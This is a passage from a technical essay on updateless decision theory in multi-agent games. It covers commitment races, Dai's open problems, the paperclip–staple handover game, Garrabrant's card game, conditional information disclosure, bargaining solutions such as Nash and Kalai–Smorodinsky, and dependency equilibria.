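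A commenter replied that a UDT agent can still reason about its opponent by proof. His version takes the action for which it can prove the highest guaranteed utility. It does at least as well as mutual cooperation when it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against itself, and in Chicken it swerves unless it can prove that the other driver will. Another commenter suggested that a human with far less computing power should go straight against this agent in Chicken, because the agent will simulate her, find that she goes straight, and swerve. The first commenter accepted this for a human who assumes that the agent's proof system is consistent. In Chicken, then, the driver who is better at predicting the other may be the one who swerves.

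"At the same time" refers to *logical time*, the order in which agents' decisions take each other into account, which need not match clock time. Each agent wants to settle its policy early, so that the others have to respond to it. It also wants to know beforehand how they will respond, but working that out takes time. Demski called the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

Alice's threat against Bob shows how the result can become indeterminate. The threat works if Bob responds to her policy. But if Bob is also updateless, he can adopt the policy of stealing no matter what Alice would do, and then her best policy is never to retaliate. Both pairs of policies are Nash equilibria, and UDT has no substitute for subgame perfection to choose between them.

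Moving up a level doesn't help if both agents do it. Halpern and Pass describe earlier work by Howard in which players choose rules for responding to each other's strategies, then rules for responding to those rules, and so on without end. Halpern and Pass judge that these hierarchies have not been useful in applications.

A commenter on Demski's essay objected that none of this is specific to UDT. The commenter argued that game theory applies however the players reason, and even to the three mating variants of the side-blotched lizard, which might not reason at all. Players who do reason can't escape a bad situation unilaterally, whichever decision theory they use. Demski had already granted that every theory must handle simultaneous choices. His complaint was that other agents can use past experience to guess what their opponents will do, whereas a UDT agent sets that experience aside.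 Much of the argument therefore depends on the claim about learning.

Most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium have them repeat the game and adjust to one another. They may actually repeat it or only imagine doing so, which is called *fictitious play*. Demski noticed that a player who knows the game repeats has reason to play differently, so the players are no longer learning about the original game. Repetition makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but by the folk theorem it also makes many other outcomes possible, some of them very bad. In Demski's words, repetition turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into stag hunt.

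The claim about learning generalises from known accounts, and Demski presented it as an intuition, without proof. He allowed that agents can reach equilibria without learning in some set-ups, though he found those set-ups artificial. Exact copies are an exception, since they can cooperate with no experience of each other. He also thought the learning might concern only logical facts, and that an agent should probably stay updateless about what it observes. If so, his argument does not weaken the case for paying in counterfactual mugging.

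The premise about priors starts from the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing their own position. One agent's instances can all choose from behind the same veil because they share a prior, but different agents may not. People's beliefs agree as well as they do because people have long learned from the same world, and a veil removes that learning. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* likewise warns that even arbitrarily capable agents might have different priors, or different ways of reasoning with limited computation, and so make incompatible demands.

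Stipulating a common prior in a toy problem wouldn't answer Demski, because two drivers in Chicken can share a prior and still prefer different equilibria. Differing priors make coordination harder still. Demski suggested that agents might *learn* to be updateless, so that similar experience gives them matching veils of ignorance, but he said it was unclear whether this would help them coordinate.

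### Whether any player can be best

Slepnev, who asked for "crisp toy problems" under Demski's essay, also doubted that the whole problem has a solution. He thought no player of multiplayer games is best, because the best choice of player depends on which other players exist. So does the choice of a theory for picking players, and so on at every further level. He thought that UDT solves part of the problem and that people should try to solve a bigger part.

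The game of Chicken is enough to prove the basic point. Suppose an agent could face either of two opponents, Rock or Yielder. Rock always goes straight. Yielder swerves against anyone whose policy is to go straight no matter what, and goes straight against everyone else.

| Policy | Against Rock | Against Yielder |
|---|---|---|
| Always go straight | 0 | 5 |
| Make the best reply to the other driver | 1 | 1 |

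The only policy that gets 5 from Yielder is to go straight no matter what, and that policy crashes into Rock. Swerving for Rock and going straight for Yielder fails too, because Yielder would see a driver who sometimes swerves and would go straight as well. So no single policy is best against both. Yielder is a realistic opponent, since giving way only to people who will never give way is a fairly natural way to drive.

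Another commenter made the more general point that when a game has several Nash equilibria and different players aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on which players one faces. Demski agreed but thought this was a bad way to think about game theory. A single agent also has no strategy that is best in every environment, but it does have one that is best given its uncertainty. He wanted an equally satisfying account of games, in which agents apply ordinary decision theory to each other without special rules. Such an account would have to derive the dependence assumption instead of taking it as given.

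*Which decision theory should we use?*, a post on the same forum, is closer to Slepnev's view. According to the post, probably no single-player decision theory would lead to Nash equilibrium play in every game if all players adopted it. Choosing among equilibria often requires information about the real situation that the game leaves out. In Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model, for example, two parties take turns making offers, and the split they reach depends on how much each loses by waiting, which a list of the possible splits doesn't include.

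Demski never asked for a strategy that beats everyone, so none of this refutes him. But it does make Slepnev's request a more reasonable next step. If a problem states its dependence assumption, we can at least work out what follows from it, even if nobody has derived the assumption from anything more basic.

### Wei Dai's list of open problems

Four years after Demski's essay, Wei Dai himself wrote that he was not sure whether UDT was even on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he listed seven problems that he knew of no definitive solution to:

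- *Indexical values.* These are values that refer to the agent itself, such as wanting money for oneself. An agent with such values may want to change them on reflection. UDT's utility function leaves them out, but people seem to have them.
- *Commitment races.* The race to commit first extends into logical time, and it isn't clear how an agent could be updateless about logical facts.
- *Anthropic reasoning.* This is reasoning from the fact that one exists as a particular observer. UDT turns disagreements about it into differences of preference, without explaining where the preferences come from.
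- *Mixed populations.* CDT agents do better than UDT agents in a population that consists mostly of UDT agents.
- *Game theory.* It is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
- *Source code.* UDT assumes that an agent has access to its own code. People don't, so how should they reason about correlations between their decisions and other people's?
- *Logical conditionals and counterfactuals.* Nobody knows how to define these so that they lead to reasonable decisions.

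The problems about source code and counterfactuals concern where a dependence assumption could come from. The mixed-population problem concerns what happens when that assumption holds for only some opponents. Dai pairs agents at random for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and nobody can tell who uses which theory. Let *c* be the share of CDT agents. If the UDT agents all choose alike and cooperate, each expects a payoff of 3(1 − *c*), while each CDT agent defects and expects 5(1 − *c*) + *c*. At *c* = 1%, a UDT agent expects 2.97 and a CDT agent expects 4.96.

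The UDT agents are not making a mistake by their own standard. They would get only 1 each if they all defected, so cooperating is better for them as long as *c* is below 2/3. Group size alone doesn't explain the result. A small group can defect on a large one and lose little by it, but a small group of UDT agents among CDT agents gains nothing similar, because everyone there defects and gets 1. The example does damage the stability argument for UDT, which says that an agent would choose to become updateless if it could, because a CDT agent in this population would lose about 2 by converting.

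### Eight things to specify

A formal problem for updateless agents with different interests should therefore state at least eight things. Each example in the table changes only one of them.

| What to specify | How a change alters the answer |
|---|---|
| Utilities, and whether they can be compared | In Chicken, the drivers' payoffs add up to 6 unless they crash. Multiplying the row driver's payoffs by 10 leaves her preferences the same, but the highest sum now has her going straight and the other swerving. |
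| Priors | Two agents who both give heads 50% expect nothing from a $10 bet on a coin. If one gives 60% and the other 40%, each expects to gain $2. |
| Observations | If both drivers in Chicken see the same coin toss, they can use it to decide who swerves. Each then expects 3, compared with 5/3 in the random equilibrium. |
| Allowed policies | If one player may use "do what the other does" and the other may use "do the opposite", no pair of actions fits both policies. |
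| What each agent can know of the other's policy, and how that policy would vary | The Prisoner's Dilemma ends in mutual cooperation between exact copies and mutual defection between independent choosers. |
| Order of commitment | In Chicken, a driver who visibly commits to going straight before the other chooses gets 5 and leaves the other with 1. |
| Disagreement point | Suppose two parties divide $10 by sharing the gain from agreement equally. They get $5 each if both would otherwise have nothing, but $7 and $3 if one of them would otherwise have $4. |
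| Test of success | In Dai's mixed population, CDT agents outscore UDT agents. Compare whole populations instead, and UDT agents average 3 while CDT agents average 1. |

The allowed policies must be chosen carefully, because some choices can make a problem inconsistent. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An agent sees two boxes and may take both or only the second. The first holds $1,000, and a reliable predictor has put $1 million in the second if it predicted that the agent would take only that one. If the agent's policy is to take only the second box when that box is empty, and both when it is full, any prediction about the agent will be false, so no such reliable predictor can exist.

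One remedy is to forbid such policies. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to make the prediction depend on the agent's policy, so that the predictor fills the second box if the agent would take only that box *on seeing it full*. The same remedy works for two agents. If each agent's action depends on the other's action, the description can run in a circle, but if it depends on the other's policy, there is a fixed object to refer to. (Policies that refer to each other's policies can still be circular, which is why programs that read each other need a careful definition.)

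Even a full specification doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Suppose that two drivers in Chicken choose independently, and that each one's prior gives the other a 50% chance of swerving. Going straight has an expected value of 2.5 and swerving has an expected value of 2, so the UDT formula gives both drivers a definite answer, which is to go straight, and they crash. Both priors were wrong, since both drivers were certain to go straight. Requiring each driver's belief about the other to be correct rules out a certain crash, but all three equilibria of Chicken remain.

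## Two small games of trade across a chance event

The drivers in Chicken want different things from the start. Two parties can also agree on a deal before a coin toss, then come into conflict because the result gives one of them a reason to back out. Counterfactual mugging has this structure with a single agent, because Omega has no interests of its own. The two games below have it with two agents who can both gain from a deal.

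### Paperclips and staples

The first game comes from Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. Clippy cares only about how many paperclips exist, and Staply only about how many staples. Omega tosses a fair coin and gives the winner control of a universe. If Clippy wins, its universe can yield either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If Staply wins, its universe can yield either 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips. The winner may keep control or hand it to the loser. (Dai used a digit of π instead of a coin, which raises the further question of what the agents are supposed not to know.)

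Here, a policy is what an agent will do if it wins. The table gives the expected numbers ex ante, with Clippy's paperclips first and Staply's staples second.

| | Staply hands over | Staply keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Clippy hands over | ½ × 10²⁰, ½ × 10²⁰ | 0, ½ × (10²⁰ + 10¹⁰) |
| Clippy keeps | ½ × (10²⁰ + 10¹⁰), 0 | ½ × 10¹⁰, ½ × 10¹⁰ |

Clippy expects more paperclips if it keeps control, whatever Staply's policy is, and the same is true of Staply and staples. But if both hand over control, each expects ten billion times as much as if both keep it. Vladimir Nesov recognised this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in a comment on Dai's post.

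The temptation to keep is tiny, though. Let *r* be the probability that Staply's policy is to hand over if Clippy's is, and *s* the probability that it is if Clippy's policy is to keep. Handing over is then worth ½ × 10²⁰ × *r* to Clippy, and keeping is worth ½ × 10²⁰ × *s* + ½ × 10¹⁰. Clippy should hand over if

$$r - s > 10^{-10}$$

One commenter would hand over only if sure that Staply would do the same with their positions reversed, and another saw no point in trading with an unknown algorithm. Both conditions are far too strict for these stakes. If Staply otherwise chooses independently, even a one-in-a-billion chance that its policy matches Clippy's, whichever policy Clippy picks, would justify handing over.

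The low threshold depends on Clippy's utility being proportional to the number of paperclips. If utility is logarithmic instead, at 20 for 10²⁰ paperclips, 10 for 10¹⁰ and 0 for none, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but *r* − *s* has to exceed ½. The commenters' caution then looks reasonable.

Suppose the coin has landed and Clippy has won. It can have 10¹⁰ paperclips or none, and nothing Staply would have done had the coin landed the other way can add to that. As Nesov put it, a winner who knows it has won can't receive the larger prize, and the loser has no leverage. He found it odd that learning a fact could lower both players' prospects whichever way it turned out. This left him unsure what to do in the digit version, but he thought a joint strategy for a coin toss should give weight to both outcomes.

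Similarly, two homeowners can agree to insure each other against fire only before they know whose house has burned down. If Clippy and Staply see how the coin lands before they make a binding agreement, and the winner then keeps control, each one's expected output is 5 × 10⁹ instead of 5 × 10¹⁹.

A hint about the coin does much less damage. Suppose Clippy believes that it will win with probability *q*. If both hand over, Clippy expects (1 − *q*) × 10²⁰ paperclips, and if both keep, it expects *q* × 10¹⁰. It therefore prefers the deal unless *q* is within about one ten-billionth of 1. With the logarithmic utility, it prefers the deal only if *q* is below 2/3.

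*Acausal trade barriers* describes a similar game without a coin. Two agents with the same tastes as Clippy and Staply each create either ten of the other's favourite item or one of their own. They get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 11 and leaves the other with nothing. The payoffs have the same order as in Dai's game before the coin lands, but here both agents receive something if both cooperate, whereas in Dai's game the agent that gives after the coin has landed never receives anything.

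The reference page *Counterfactual Mugging* reports a distinction between *all-upside* cases, in which updateless choice leaves the agent better off in its actual situation, and *mixed-upside* cases, in which the benefit goes to other possible versions of the agent. Handing over in Dai's game is mixed-upside, like paying Omega. The page also describes the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, a variant in which Omega asks for $100 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and in either case pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 however the coin lands, so it doesn't have to count gains in a world that never happened.

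Nesov noted that random policies would give the players something to bargain about. Staply might offer to hand over control with only some probability *y* in return for Clippy always handing over control, and Clippy would gain from any *y* above 10⁻¹⁰. But each time Staply kept control, it would gain 10¹⁰ staples and cost Clippy 10²⁰ paperclips. Staply would therefore get almost nothing more from unequal terms than from both players always handing over control.

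### Garrabrant's card game

In the second game, which Scott Garrabrant published in June 2018, the agents have more to bargain about. Player A receives a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and may show it to player B. B then reports a probability *p* that the card is High. A loses *p*² dollars. B loses *p*² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − *p*)² if it is High, so B does best to report what it believes. B can't see A, only the card if A shows it, but is very good at predicting how A reasons. They play once, and A sees that its card is Low.

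If A shows a Low card, B reports 0 and A loses nothing, which is the best possible result once the card is dealt. Before the deal, A also has to consider what B would infer if A had a High card and hid it.

| A's policy | B's report on Low | B's report on High | A's average loss | B's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide both | ½ | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Show only Low | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Show only High | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
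| Show both | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |

If A's policy is to show a Low card, B can tell that a hidden card is High, and A loses a full dollar whenever it is. So A should hide the Low card and accept a loss of a quarter. (The summary of the game in *Counterfactual Mugging* has A doing better on average by always showing the card, which is the wrong way round.)

Showing a Low card only some of the time doesn't help either. An honest B's reports average ½ over the two cards, whatever A's policy is, and the average of *p*² is lowest when *p* doesn't vary. For example, if A shows a Low card half the time, B reports 2/3 on a hidden card and A loses 1/3 on average.

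B doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. Suppose A's policy is to show only a Low card, and B recognises this with probability *k* and otherwise believes that A always hides. On a High card, A then loses 1 with probability *k* and ¼ the rest of the time. A's average loss over both cards is 1/8 + 3*k*/8, which is more than the ¼ A loses by always hiding if *k* is above one third.

According to the same reference page, Garrabrant prefers this game to counterfactual mugging because Omega seems to be trying to trick the agent in counterfactual mugging, whereas here A creates the problem by wanting to keep a secret. This addresses the objection of readers who refuse to pay because they distrust Omega, but someone who accepts the whole set-up may still think that the High card no longer matters.

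Economists study similar problems as *verifiable disclosure*, in which a sender's messages can be vague but never false. Zhang (2022) gives conditions under which the sender gains nothing from being able to commit to a policy. In this game, however, committing halves A's average loss. If A decides only after seeing the card, and B expects this, A shows a Low card and loses ½ on average instead of ¼.

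*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) reports a result by Titova and Zhang that explains the difference. It applies to senders, like A, whose payoff depends only on what the receiver does. Such a sender can get the commitment payoff without commitment only if some best policy involves no randomness and never leaves the sender wanting to reveal everything. Always hiding the card meets the first condition but not the second, because A wants to reveal a Low card. An updateless A still gets the commitment payoff if B can predict that A will hide a Low card.

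### A deal about the High card

Garrabrant stipulated that B isn't trying to make a deal, so the deal worked out here is an addition to his game.

A deal can help both players only if B sometimes reports a number it doesn't believe. If B honestly reports its belief *p*, it expects to lose *p*(1 − *p*) and A loses *p*², for a total of *p*. Since *p* averages ½, the two average losses always add up to ½, so whatever A saves by keeping the card secret, B loses.

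Suppose A agrees to show every card, and B commits to report 0 on Low and some number *x* on High. Their average losses are

$$L_A = \frac{x^2}{2}, \qquad L_B = \frac{(1-x)^2}{2}$$

With *x* = ½, each loses 1/8 on average, half of what each loses when A hides every card. This report also minimizes the sum of their losses. Compared with having no deal, A does better if *x* is below √½ (about 0.71), and B does better if *x* is above 1 − √½ (about 0.29). Between these bounds both gain, but they prefer different values of *x*.

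| B's report on High | A's average loss | B's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.245 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.245 | 0.045 |

Only B wants to break the deal. Once A has shown a High card, it can't take the card back, and B loses nothing by reporting 1 but loses ¼ by reporting ½. If A foresees that B will report 1, it hides every card, and they each lose ¼ again.

A needs to be bound less than B does. The deal has to specify what B reports if A hides the card anyway, and if that report is 1, A has no reason to hide either card.

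Unlike the trade in Dai's game, the deal at *x* = ½ also leaves neither player worse off than without a deal, whichever card A draws. On a High card, each loses ¼, as each would have if A had hidden it. On a Low card, each loses nothing. The players could get the same result if A showed Low cards and hid High ones, and B promised to report ½ on a hidden card even though it would have to be High. For any other *x*, one player does worse on a High card than without the deal.

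### Disclosure that depends on a commitment

A would show a High card only if B were already bound. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents who can formally make disclosure conditional in this way. In its model, chance gives each player a *type*, which is private information such as A's card. Each player then submits a *device* that reads the other players' devices and, based on them, chooses an action and whether to disclose the player's type to each of the others. A player can withhold its type but can't fake it.

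To sustain an agreement, all players submit devices that work as follows.

1. If every other device is the agreed one, disclose the type and take the agreed action.
2. If some player has submitted a different device, don't disclose to that player, and take the action that punishes it most.

Players can sustain any feasible payoffs in this way if the payoffs are *interim individually rational*. This means that each player, knowing its own type, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it and kept their types hidden. DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove that every equilibrium has such payoffs.

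In their main example, country 1 offers country 2 a share of a territory, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong. Inspectors could verify this, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. Suppose country 2 wins a war with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, the territory is worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. By the formula in the longer workshop version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), country 1 offers only 0.2 if it thinks the probability of a strong army is below 2/3. A weak country 2 accepts this offer, but a strong one fights, which is worth 0.6 to it and 0.2 to country 1. If a strong country 2 admitted inspectors, the offer would rise to 0.6, which is no better for it than fighting, and the inspection would also expose its weak point.

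With a conditional device, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning and to leave the weak point alone. If the army is strong, country 2 gets 0.7 and country 1 gets 0.3, so each gains 0.1. If the army is weak, country 1 has to give 0.3 when 0.2 would have been enough, and it would like to take back its promise. The promise can still be worth making. If country 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that the army is strong, it expects 0.46 with the promise and 0.44 without it.

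Conditional disclosure isn't always necessary. If country 2 had no weak point, it would admit the inspectors when strong, and country 1 would take a refusal as a sign of weakness. Economists call this *unravelling*, and the same inference reveals A's High card. The condition is also unnecessary if country 2 can disclose its strength without revealing its weak point.

The workshop version also describes an auction in which two firms both pay their bids, whoever wins. Each firm's value for the prize, *v*, is private and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value and each bids *v*²/2. Firms with values of 0.8 and 0.6 bid 0.32 and 0.18, so the winner gains 0.48 and the other firm loses 0.18. With conditional devices, the firm with the higher value can bid a tiny amount and the other nothing, which is better for both. Promises alone wouldn't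 achieve this, because the firm with the lower value would exaggerate it.

In the card game, B's harshest punishment is to report 1 whatever the card is, and A's is to hide the card, which makes B lose ¼. The devices can therefore sustain the deal with *x* = ½, but also any other *x* from about 0.29 to 1, including values at which A does worse than with no deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton leave open which of these agreements the players would reach.

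DiGiovanni and Clifton's players choose devices after learning their types. For Clippy and Staply, that means after both have seen the coin, when the winner can secure 10¹⁰ of its own product whatever the loser does. No lower payoff is interim individually rational for the winner, so a device submitted then can't get it to accept less. A device submitted before the toss can, because an agent that breaks the agreement at that stage loses its 50% chance of 10²⁰. Judging payoffs ex ante therefore allows trades that DiGiovanni and Clifton's condition excludes.

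The devices also require a lot of transparency. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems at the time had the necessary abilities, and that an agent that shares its code may also give away its private information. They suggest, among other options, that the agents put copies of themselves in a sealed box. The copies read each other's code and report only what the devices decide, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything else. In the card game, a leak would harm A, since B would learn the card without having promised anything.

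### The two games on the checklist

The eight items that a formal problem has to specify come out as follows. The card game's column includes the deal.

| What to specify | Paperclips and staples | Card game |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | Proportional to each agent's own product, with no common unit | Dollars lost, so the two losses can be added |
| Priors | Both give each result ½ | Both give each card ½ |
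| Observations | Both see the coin | A sees the card, and B sees it only if A shows it |
| Allowed policies | Hand over or keep after winning | A shows or hides each card, and B's report may depend on what A does |
| Knowledge of the other's policy, and dependence | Dai doesn't say | B predicts A's policy, and A knows what B has committed to |
| Order of commitment | Before the toss, if at all | B commits before A shows the card |
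| Disagreement point | Both keep, for ½ × 10¹⁰ each | A hides every card, for a loss of ¼ each |
| Test of success | Expected output of one's own product, ex ante | Average loss, ex ante |

The gap in Dai's column came up in the comments on his post. One reader asked whether Clippy knows that Staply would have made the same choice, which another had taken as implied. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs alone don't determine what the players should do.

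Garrabrant's original game avoids this gap because its rules fix B's behaviour. The single-agent UDT formula is therefore enough to show that A should hide the card. If B can also choose what to commit to, *x* depends on both players' policies, and the formula no longer determines where *x* falls between 0.29 and 0.71.

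## Choosing one agreement among many

The players in the card game may both want to cooperate, and each believe that the other does too, but still not know which value of *x* to plan for. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "cooperate if the other does" is a complete instruction because there is only one way to cooperate. When the players' positions are unequal, they could equalize their efforts, their gains, or the fraction each gets of the most it could get, and these lead to different deals.

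### Three rules for dividing a gain

A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one outcome from the feasible agreements and the disagreement point. Let *g*ᵢ be agent *i*'s gain from an agreement, which is its expected utility under the agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point. Let *m*ᵢ be the largest gain agent *i* could get without making the other worse off than at the disagreement point. An agreement is *Pareto optimal* if no feasible agreement is a Pareto improvement on it. Three well-known solutions are:

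- The *Nash solution* picks the agreement with the highest product *g*₁*g*₂. (It has nothing to do with Nash equilibrium except that John Nash proposed both.)
- The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* picks the Pareto-optimal agreement at which *g*₁/*m*₁ = *g*₂/*m*₂, so both agents get the same fraction of their largest possible gain.
- The *equal-gains solution*, which economists call egalitarian, picks the Pareto-optimal agreement at which *g*₁ = *g*₂.

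Economists compare such rules by the axioms they satisfy. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, calls a solution standard if it meets three conditions. It never picks an agreement when another would be better for everyone, it treats agents in interchangeable positions alike, and its choice doesn't change if we multiply one agent's utilities by a positive number or add a constant to them. The Nash solution is the only standard solution that also satisfies *independence*, which means that removing agreements the rule did not pick doesn't change its choice. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only standard one that satisfies *monotonicity*, which means that adding new agreements never leaves an agent with less, as long as the other agent's largest possible gain stays the same.

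A small example shows how the Nash solution violates monotonicity. Suppose two agents can choose any lottery over the gains (10, 0), (0, 10), (7.5, 7.5) and (0, 0). All three rules pick (7.5, 7.5). Now suppose (10, 7) is also available. The largest possible gain is still 10 for each agent, but the Nash solution moves to (10, 7). The new option therefore lowers agent 2's gain from 7.5 to 7, even though there is more to share. The other two rules give each agent about 7.69.

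The equal-gains solution isn't standard, because "equal" has no meaning until the two utilities have a common unit. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes this as a split in bargaining theory. In the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, utilities are numbers without concrete meaning, while in the equal-gains solution they are real quantities, such as what someone would be willing to pay. UDT's utilities are also numbers without concrete meaning, so an updateless agent would need a further reason to accept a common unit.

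### A lopsided handover game

The following variant of Dai's paperclip game is an original calculation, worked out here to compare the rules. A fair coin gives one of two agents control of a resource. The winner gets 1 if it keeps control. Handing over everything would be worth 10 to agent 1 if agent 2 did it, but only 4 to agent 2 if agent 1 did it. Partial handovers count in proportion. Let *x* be the share that agent 1 hands over if it wins, and *y* the share that agent 2 hands over if it wins. If both keep control, each expects ½. Compared with that, their ex ante gains are

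$$g_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(10y - x), \qquad g_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(4x - y)$$

If both shares are below 1, both agents would gain by raising them in proportion, so at least one share is 1 in any Pareto-optimal deal. All three rules set *x* = 1 but differ in what agent 2 does in return.

| Rule | Agent 2's share *y* | Agent 1's gain | Agent 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.88 | 3.9 | 1.56 |
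| Equal gains | 5/11 (about 0.45) | 1.77 | 1.77 |

With *x* = 1, the Nash product is ¼(10*y* − 1)(4 − *y*), which rises until *y* = 2.05, so the best feasible value is *y* = 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is *y* = 0.88, which gives each agent 80% of its largest possible gain. That largest gain is 4.875 for agent 1 (at *y* = 1 and *x* = ¼) and 1.95 for agent 2 (at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.1). The agents gain equally when 10*y* − 1 = 4 − *y*, so *y* = 5/11, or about 0.45.

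The choice of axioms matters in this example. If we divide agent 1's utilities by 10, its preferences stay the same, and so do the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky deals. But the equal-gains deal now has agent 2 hand over everything and agent 1 only 49%. If the agents instead rule out deals in which agent 1 hands over a smaller share than agent 2, all three deals in the table are still allowed, and the Nash and equal-gains solutions don't change. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to *y* = 0.83, because agent 1's largest possible gain has fallen to 4.5.

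Suppose that agent 1 believes in the Nash solution and agent 2 in equal gains, and each hands over control only if the other meets its rule. Agent 1 will hand over everything if agent 2's policy is to do the same, and otherwise nothing. Agent 2 will hand over 5/11 if agent 1's policy is to hand over everything, and otherwise nothing. Agent 2 never hands over more than 5/11, so agent 1 keeps control, and so does agent 2. Neither gains anything, although either rule would have given each agent a gain of at least 1.5.

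Insisting can look reasonable to both agents beforehand. If agent 1 insists on its rule, it gets 4.5 when agent 2 gives way and nothing when agent 2 insists too. Accepting agent 2's rule would get it 1.77, so insisting is better if it thinks agent 2 will insist with probability below 0.61. The same calculation for agent 2 gives a threshold of only 0.15, because getting its way would gain it only 0.27. If each thinks the other has a 10% chance of insisting, both insist.

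Birkeland (2011), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, reaches a similar result in a model of two people who care about fairness as well as money. If both care strongly about fairness but disagree about what is fair, they don't reach an agreement, whereas two purely selfish bargainers always do.

### Cooperation between agents who reason alike

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studied a case where the parties can't negotiate. A large enough universe probably contains agents who reason much as we do, have different values and are too far away ever to interact with us. If we decide to promote their values as well as our own, that is evidence that they are doing the same for ours. The agents still have to settle on a compromise, so Treutlein modelled the case as a bargaining problem.

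He assumed that each agent's utility is a sum of contributions from every agent's actions. The outcome is then Pareto optimal if all the agents maximise the same weighted sum of utilities, with positive weights, but not if two agents use different weights and their options vary smoothly.

One of his examples shows why. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on Alice's goals or on Bob's. Alice's utility is the number of units spent on her. Bob's utility has diminishing returns, so *z* units from one of them are worth √(2*z*) to him. Suppose Alice weights Bob's utility the same as her own, while Bob weights his own three times as much as hers. Alice then spends 0.5 on Bob, and Bob spends 4.5 on himself, so Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 4. If both gave Bob's utility a weight of about 2.24, each would spend 2.5 on him. Alice would still get 10, and Bob would get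 4.47.

So the agents need common weights. Caspar Oesterheld had suggested finding them by *normalising*, which means rescaling the utility functions to have equal variance before adding them. Treutlein argues against this with a two-agent game whose four outcomes have utilities (0, 0), (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). If each agent pursues its own goals, they get (0, 0). The two utility functions already have equal variance, and their sum is highest at (−1, 3), so agent 1 loses by joining the compromise. Treutlein notes that updateless agents would also refuse such a compromise, since they have some prior by which to judge whether a trade is worth making. He would first pick the outcome using a bargaining solution, then work out the weights from it.

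In the handover game, weights alone can't determine two of the three deals. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains outcomes maximise a weighted sum only if agent 2's gain has ten times the weight of agent 1's. The sum is then *g*₁ + 10*g*₂ = 19.5*x*, which doesn't depend on *y*, so an agent maximising it has no reason to choose 0.88 over any other share. Treutlein discusses such ties and thinks they are unlikely in practice.

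He favours the Nash solution as the compromise that similar agents would most likely find independently. It is simple, and several sets of plausible axioms lead to it. It also follows from a version of Rubinstein's model of alternating offers in which talks may break down after each refusal. This version has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, which approaches the Nash solution as the chance of breakdown goes to zero. This last argument is weaker for updateless agents, because they don't accept subgame perfection. An updateless agent could refuse every offer below 90% even when refusing leaves it worse off.

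Treutlein's case against Kalai–Smorodinsky includes an example where three agents divide one unit of utility and two of them have the same goals. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives half to the shared goals and half to the third agent's. The Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared goals, which Treutlein thinks is fairer because it treats each agent as one party. But under the Nash solution, an agent that could turn itself into nine bargainers with identical goals would get 90% of the utility against a single opponent.

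### Dependency equilibria

Under each of the three rules, an agent that hands over control would do better by keeping it if the other's policy stayed fixed, so none of these deals is a Nash equilibrium. Treutlein therefore uses the *dependency equilibrium*, which Spohn introduced to make cooperation rational in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution *p* over the players' actions. It must satisfy the following condition for every player *k*, every action *i* that *k* takes with positive probability, and every alternative *j*:

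$$E_p[U_k \mid k \text{ plays } i] \;\ge\; E_p[U_k \mid k \text{ plays } j]$$

*Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) gives the definition in this form. The players maximise *conditional* expected utility. If *p* gives *j* a probability of zero, the right-hand side is undefined. Spohn's official definition avoids this by using a sequence of distributions that approach *p* and give every combination of actions positive probability.

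In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, suppose both players cooperate with probability 1 − *ε* and both defect with probability *ε*. A player then expects 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium in the limit as *ε* goes to zero. Other dependency equilibria have payoffs between those of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. For example, suppose both cooperate with probability 2/7, both defect with probability 3/7, and each outcome in which only one player cooperates has probability 1/7. The other player then cooperates with probability 2/3 if she cooperates and 1/4 if she defects, so both actions have an expected payoff of 2. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) proves that every game of this type has infinitely many dependency equilibria that are Pareto improvements on mutual defection.

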